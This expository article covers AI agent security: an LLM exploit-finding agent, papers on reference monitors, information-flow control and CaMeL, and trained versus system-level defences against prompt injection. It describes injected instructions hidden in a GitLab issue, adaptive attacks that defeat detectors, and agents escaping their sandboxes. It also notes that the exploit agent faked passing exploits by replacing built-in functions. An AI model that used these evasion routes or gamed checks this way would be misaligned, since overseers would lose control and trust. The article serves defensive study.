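| Explode.js | 61 | 14 | 0 |
| LLMVD.js | 433 | 244 | 36 |

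Some of the gap on the first set comes from how the comparison works. NodeMedic-FINE handles only two of the four types of flaw, and Explode.js improves from 61 to 223 when given the file to examine. Even so, LLMVD.js found almost twice as many without that help. The second set favoured NodeMedic-FINE because it consisted of packages that tool had already flagged, but LLMVD.js still did far better. LLMVD.js used GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, and cost about nine cents per package.

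A model might remember published flaws from its training data. To check, the researchers renamed variables and functions, removed comments and changed the layout in a sample of 143 packages. LLMVD.js had exploited 108 of them before the changes and exploited 107 afterwards. The result suggests progress, since renamed variables had caused many of the errors in the 2024 study, although finding flaws and completing code are different tasks. The one package it could no longer exploit was lodash, a large library. Without meaningful names, the agent searched through some 1,046 files and reported nothing. Obfuscation may still work against an agent when the program is large.

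The recently released packages were a harder and more realistic test. LLMVD.js produced 84 exploits that passed the automatic check, but Ni and colleagues accepted only 36. In many of the others, the agent had replaced built-in functions with its own versions or called internal code that an outsider couldn't reach. The rules were strict, so some of the rejected exploits may point to real flaws. The researchers reported all 36 accepted exploits to the packages' maintainers, three of whom had acknowledged the reports by the time of the paper.

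The three researchers expect that the benefit of tightly integrating traditional program analysis with models "may quickly diminish" as the models improve, even though Christodorescu, one of the three, built his early career on program analysis. They don't want to abandon it, however. The conventional tools exploited eight packages in which LLMVD.js had found no working exploit, and program analysis can give formal guarantees that an agent's search can't.

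### Workshops and joint reports

Attackers can also use a cheap tool for finding flaws. Google hosted a workshop on this dual-use problem in June 2023, which Stanford and the University of Wisconsin–Madison helped to organise. Christodorescu is one of 23 authors of the resulting monograph, by Barrett and colleagues. They discuss how generative AI helps attackers invent new attacks and speed up old ones, and set short-term and long-term goals for researchers. In the abstract, they say they report some of the workshop's findings and don't aim to be comprehensive.

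The monograph is therefore a poor guide to Christodorescu's own opinions. So are a 2024 report on policy and technology for generative AI, which summarises discussions among people with different interests, and the Computing Research Association panel that he and Jha moderated that year. The SAGAI workshops are a better guide, because he and his fellow organisers stated their own position when they announced the 2025 meeting.

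A 2026 paper by some fifty authors, including Christodorescu, Jha, Song and Shams, mainly lists open research problems in the privacy and security of agents. The authors also argue that engineers should design agents from the start to respect the norms of the setting that information comes from. They draw on Contextual Integrity, co-author Helen Nissenbaum's theory that these norms determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. For example, a patient's test results may go to a specialist but not to an employer.

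## The argument that AI agents need security outside the model

Two papers set out Christodorescu's second position in full. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues ask what goes wrong when engineers apply established computer security principles to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it.

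A component can be untrusted without being malicious. An operating system treats every program it runs as untrusted, including the harmless ones, so that its safety doesn't depend on identifying the malicious ones. Similarly, the security argument for an agent has to hold whichever model the agent uses. Christodorescu and colleagues call training a model to resist attacks useful but often insufficient.

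### The parts that have to work

The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. In an agent, it includes the host operating system, the sandbox that isolates the agent, the security policy and the reference monitor. The reference monitor checks each requested action, such as opening a file or sending a message, against the policy and permits or rejects it. The model, which requests these actions, is outside the TCB, and so are most of its tools.

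The monitor relies on two old rules. Least privilege means a component gets only the permissions its task needs. Complete mediation means the monitor checks every request. If both rules hold, an attacker who completely deceives the model still cannot get it to do anything the policy forbids.

Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a second LLM as a reference monitor, even though it could read the user's request and judge each action in context. They argue that it might stop unauthorised requests 99% of the time and leave an attacker the other 1% to exploit. In most engineering, such failures happen by chance, but an attacker can search for the inputs that cause them.

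### A comment on one GitLab issue

Suppose a user of GitLab, a service for managing software projects, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but it can't access anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If someone has hidden an instruction in the issue telling the agent to open another project, and the model follows it, the monitor rejects the request.

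The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent now has to read the whole discussion but no longer needs to write anything. The safe way to change its permissions is to clear its memory of the conversation and derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent then loses whatever it had learned. If it keeps its memory, the system has to work out new permissions while the model's context still contains text from the page, which an attacker may have written.

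Christodorescu and colleagues also point out in the summary that a helpful agent may need to act on something it finds on the page. If issue 745 depends on a second issue, for example, the agent would read both. In their view, whether this is a sensible adjustment or a prompt injection depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

Phone apps avoid most of this because they do a fixed set of things. The developer can declare an app's permissions before anyone installs it, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, and its developer doesn't know what the next request will be.

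### Separating instructions, writing policies, tracking data

The two papers propose three mechanisms, none of which anyone can yet build with the guarantees they want.

The first is to separate instructions from data. Processors do this for ordinary programs by marking an area of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that data supplied by an attacker can't run directly as code. An LLM's input has no such division. Developers can tag part of it as data and train the model not to obey that part, but training doesn't guarantee that it won't, and an attacker may find a way around it. There is no agreed formal definition of the separation, and nobody has shown that a capable LLM can provably respect it. Strict separation would also stop agents from learning to use a tool by reading its documentation. Even perfect separation wouldn't be enough, because a misleading example in a tool's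 description can lead the model to fill in a wrong value without following any instruction.

The second mechanism turns natural-language requests into formal policies. Let N be the request, together with any other rules written in ordinary language, and P the formal policy. The two should agree on every action a in every state s that the system can reach:

N permits a in s ⟺ P permits a in s

No program can simply check whether N and P agree, because N is ambiguous. "Do not share sensitive data" has no definite meaning until someone says which data are sensitive and who counts as an outsider. An automatic judge would be probabilistic too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore sets more modest goals: an agreed vocabulary for actions and concepts, restricted forms of language that make the check more reliable, and a limit on how far P can diverge from N.

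The third is information-flow control, which Christodorescu had already worked on for phones. It could let a coding agent use a secret key to upload a finished program while stopping the agent from sending the key anywhere else. But its labels have to follow the data, and an LLM mixes all its inputs. If it reads items x₁ to xₙ, the only safe assumption at present is that its output carries all their labels:

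L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

An agent that has read a medical letter, a calendar and a weather page would then have to treat even its weather report as medical data. Soon everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. One proposed remedy is to remove an input, run the model again and see whether its action changes. Another is to let a person or a rule authorise exceptions, but deciding when an exception is safe is an old, unsolved problem.

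### Why checking every route is hard

Complete mediation assumes that the designer knows every way to perform an operation. When Apple required apps to ask permission before using an iPhone's advertising identifier, some apps combined other details, such as the time zone, mobile carrier and free disk space, to recognise the user anyway. *Formal Analysis of the API Proxy Problem* (Jha, Christodorescu and Pham, 2023) studies such substitutes. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions a system offers to programs, though the paper also uses the term for a single function.

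Let a be the protected fact, F the available functions and U(a, F′) the uncertainty about a that remains once an app has the results of the functions in F′. The problem is to decide whether there is a group of at most k functions that reveals enough about a:

F′ ⊆ F, |F′| ≤ k, U(a, F′) ≤ α

Jha and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time when there are many functions, and Android has more than 35,000. They also give a fast approximation that repeatedly adds the function that reveals the most about a. It may restrict more functions than necessary, which reduces usefulness but, they argue, not security. Their formula for U contains a slip, because it uses mutual information, which rises as functions are added. The argument only works with a quantity that falls, such as conditional entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty.

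The paper is about phones, and a hard worst case doesn't mean that every real system is hard to secure. Still, agents are probably harder to secure than phones, because someone can list Android's functions, while an agent with a command line can combine programs in ways nobody has listed.

A designer can sometimes avoid the search by checking at a point where all the routes meet. SELinux, a security system for Linux, attaches its checks to the file itself, so the path a program used to reach it doesn't matter. Similarly, ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents from Christodorescu and colleagues, checks the requests the browser sends to websites. The browser has to send a request whatever the agent clicks, so ceLLMate doesn't need a policy about clicks and keystrokes, which would be unworkable.

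### The evidence from eleven attacks

Both papers analyse the same eleven attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and Cursor. For each attack, they list the security principles the product violated.

| Principle | Attacks that involved a violation |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Protecting the TCB from tampering | 2 |
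| Allowing for human error | 2 |

These counts come from the papers' summary table, which doesn't quite match the text. The text of the revised *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds least privilege for one ChatGPT attack, and complete mediation and tampering for Cursor. Including them would raise the middle three counts to seven, four and three.

These attacks were chosen as illustrations, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. Ten of the eleven come from write-ups by Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the 2025 paper. The perfect score for information flow also means less than it seems to, because almost any data theft is by definition a forbidden flow of information. Nobody built the proposed defences and repeated the attacks against them, and for several cases the papers say that a strong defence would need one of the mechanisms that don't exist yet. The attacks do make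 it plausible that these products lacked ordinary security engineering.

### The case for training the model

The rival view, that developers should make the model itself resistant to prompt injection, has gained a lot of ground. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which trains Claude by exposing it to injected instructions in simulated web pages and rewarding it for refusing them. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time, and that the rate for Opus 4.8 in Chrome was below 0.08% in internal tests. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar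 or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

Trained resistance also doesn't require a policy for each task or take tools away from the agent. It can use the model's understanding of what the user wants, which a formal rule often can't express. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls can require engineering work and make agents slower and less useful. If attacks almost never succeed, many companies may reasonably decide that trained resistance is enough.

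Whether it is enough depends on how well the defences withstand an attacker who adapts. VentureBeat reported that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Later models are much better, but the success rate of a single attempt is still a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed. A perfect score on 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a real attack success rate of around 2%, even if every scenario was an independent trial.

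Detection has a similar weakness. DataSentinel has a second model repeat a secret word while it reads suspect text, on the theory that an injected instruction would distract it. This worked almost perfectly against existing attacks. But the secret and the suspect text are in the same input, so an adaptive attack can make the model both return the word and carry out the injected task. Antivirus scanners failed similarly when virus writers could test new disguises against them.

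*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures from studies of this kind that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences for separating instructions from data. That goes further than the evidence, because the adaptive attacks it cites are mostly from 2025 or earlier and don't show that the models of late 2026 would fall as easily. The weaker claim that nobody can yet guarantee a model's resistance has better support. Anthropic itself wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Training also can't repair faults in the software around a model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four attacks within ten days, one of which exploited a browser extension.

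In practice the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mainly about what should happen after the model has been fooled. Anthropic describes its classifiers, which screen requests for misuse, as one part of a set of safeguards that also includes access controls, and it admits that a wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests. Díaz, Kern and Olive, in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, call their company's approach a hybrid defence in depth.

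### Can a policy do without a trusted model?

The weakest point in Christodorescu's position is that someone or something has to write the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Context is Key in Agent Security* that existing systems rely on hand-written policies or on asking the user, and argue that agents with many abilities need a design that can handle far more situations. If an LLM writes the policy instead, the TCB includes an LLM, which the design was supposed to keep out.

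Progent is a policy language for agents' tool calls. People can write its policies, or an LLM can generate and update them. Christodorescu and colleagues cite tests in which it cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents stayed useful. That is a large improvement, but some attacks still succeeded. The remaining rate happens to be close to what Opus 5 achieved on a different test, run by Gray Swan.

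A partial solution is to have the model write the policy when it has seen only the user's request. In the GitLab example, the first policy could come from the user's one sentence. The model may still misunderstand the request, but no web page has influenced it. Such a mistake can be harmful, though it is preferable to one that an attacker has chosen. The drawback is that the policy can't account for anything the agent discovers later.

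Companies are already adopting defenses that haven't been verified. Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise now uses a design by Tsai and Bagdasarian to check agents' proposed actions against the user's intent and rules written in plain language, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Any system that interprets plain language is likely to make some mistakes, so this one probably falls short of the predictable monitor that the two papers call for.

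Google Research's 2026 report on contextual norms, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, bears on what such a policy should contain. Park's *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, describes the report's central design as an engine that checks an action against the norms of the situation before the agent performs it. Its example is a comment on a children's website that tells visitors not to swear. Although the instruction comes from outside, an agent that follows it is behaving well, because what matters is whether the resulting action is appropriate.

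Norms also matter when there is no attacker. In *PrivacyFlow*'s (2026) tests, most leaks occurred on steps where the agent completed its task but told someone more than they were entitled to know. However, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance, since one request can take an agent through several settings. The contextual approach helps policy writers ask a better question, but they still have to turn the answer into a rule that a monitor can enforce.

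### What CaMeL gives up

CaMeL is designed to keep the plan separate from the data. The model first writes a small program based on the user's request. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and prevents untrusted data from changing which steps run next. A hostile e-mail can still supply false information, but it can't add a step that forwards the user's invoices.

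The GitLab summary shows the loss most clearly. If the plan is to read issue 745 and summarise it, the agent won't follow the link to the second issue unless the plan allows for that. CaMeL also assumes tools with clear meanings, such as "send e-mail", and doesn't suit an agent that works by clicking on a screen. Christodorescu and colleagues say that designs like CaMeL sacrifice some interactivity, but neither paper reports how many tasks CaMeL fails to complete as a result. This is a serious gap in the argument, because developers choosing between a trained model and an outside control need to know how much the control would limit the agent.

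### Whether containment will hold

A more capable model may also be better at finding holes in its sandbox. In 2026, OpenAI agents in internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off, got around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this containment had not followed the principles. Some routes out went unchecked, information passed between runs that should have been separate, and the agents had more access than they needed. On this view, the incident is a reason to improve containment and doesn't show that containment can't work.

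The diagnosis is convincing, but the reply is too easy, because one can describe almost any escape afterwards as a failure of complete mediation. Incidents then never count against the principles, even though the systems keep failing. The API-proxy result is a reason to expect more unchecked routes. The paper does admit that such systems are hard to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services.

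Its better argument is that explicit rules are easier to improve. An engineer can read a policy, check it against a specification and see why it blocked an action. If a new policy permits only actions that the old one permitted, everything the old one blocked stays blocked, provided the enforcement works. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on the prompt-injection tests, but it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated when Anthropic tested agents without the usual extra safeguards.

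The paper limits its claims to actions at the boundary of the system. A forbidden action should fail whether an attacker, an error or a misaligned goal caused it, but the paper doesn't address how to remove deception from models, or existential risk more broadly. An agent that read issue 745 and deliberately gave the user a false summary would break none of the rules in the example.
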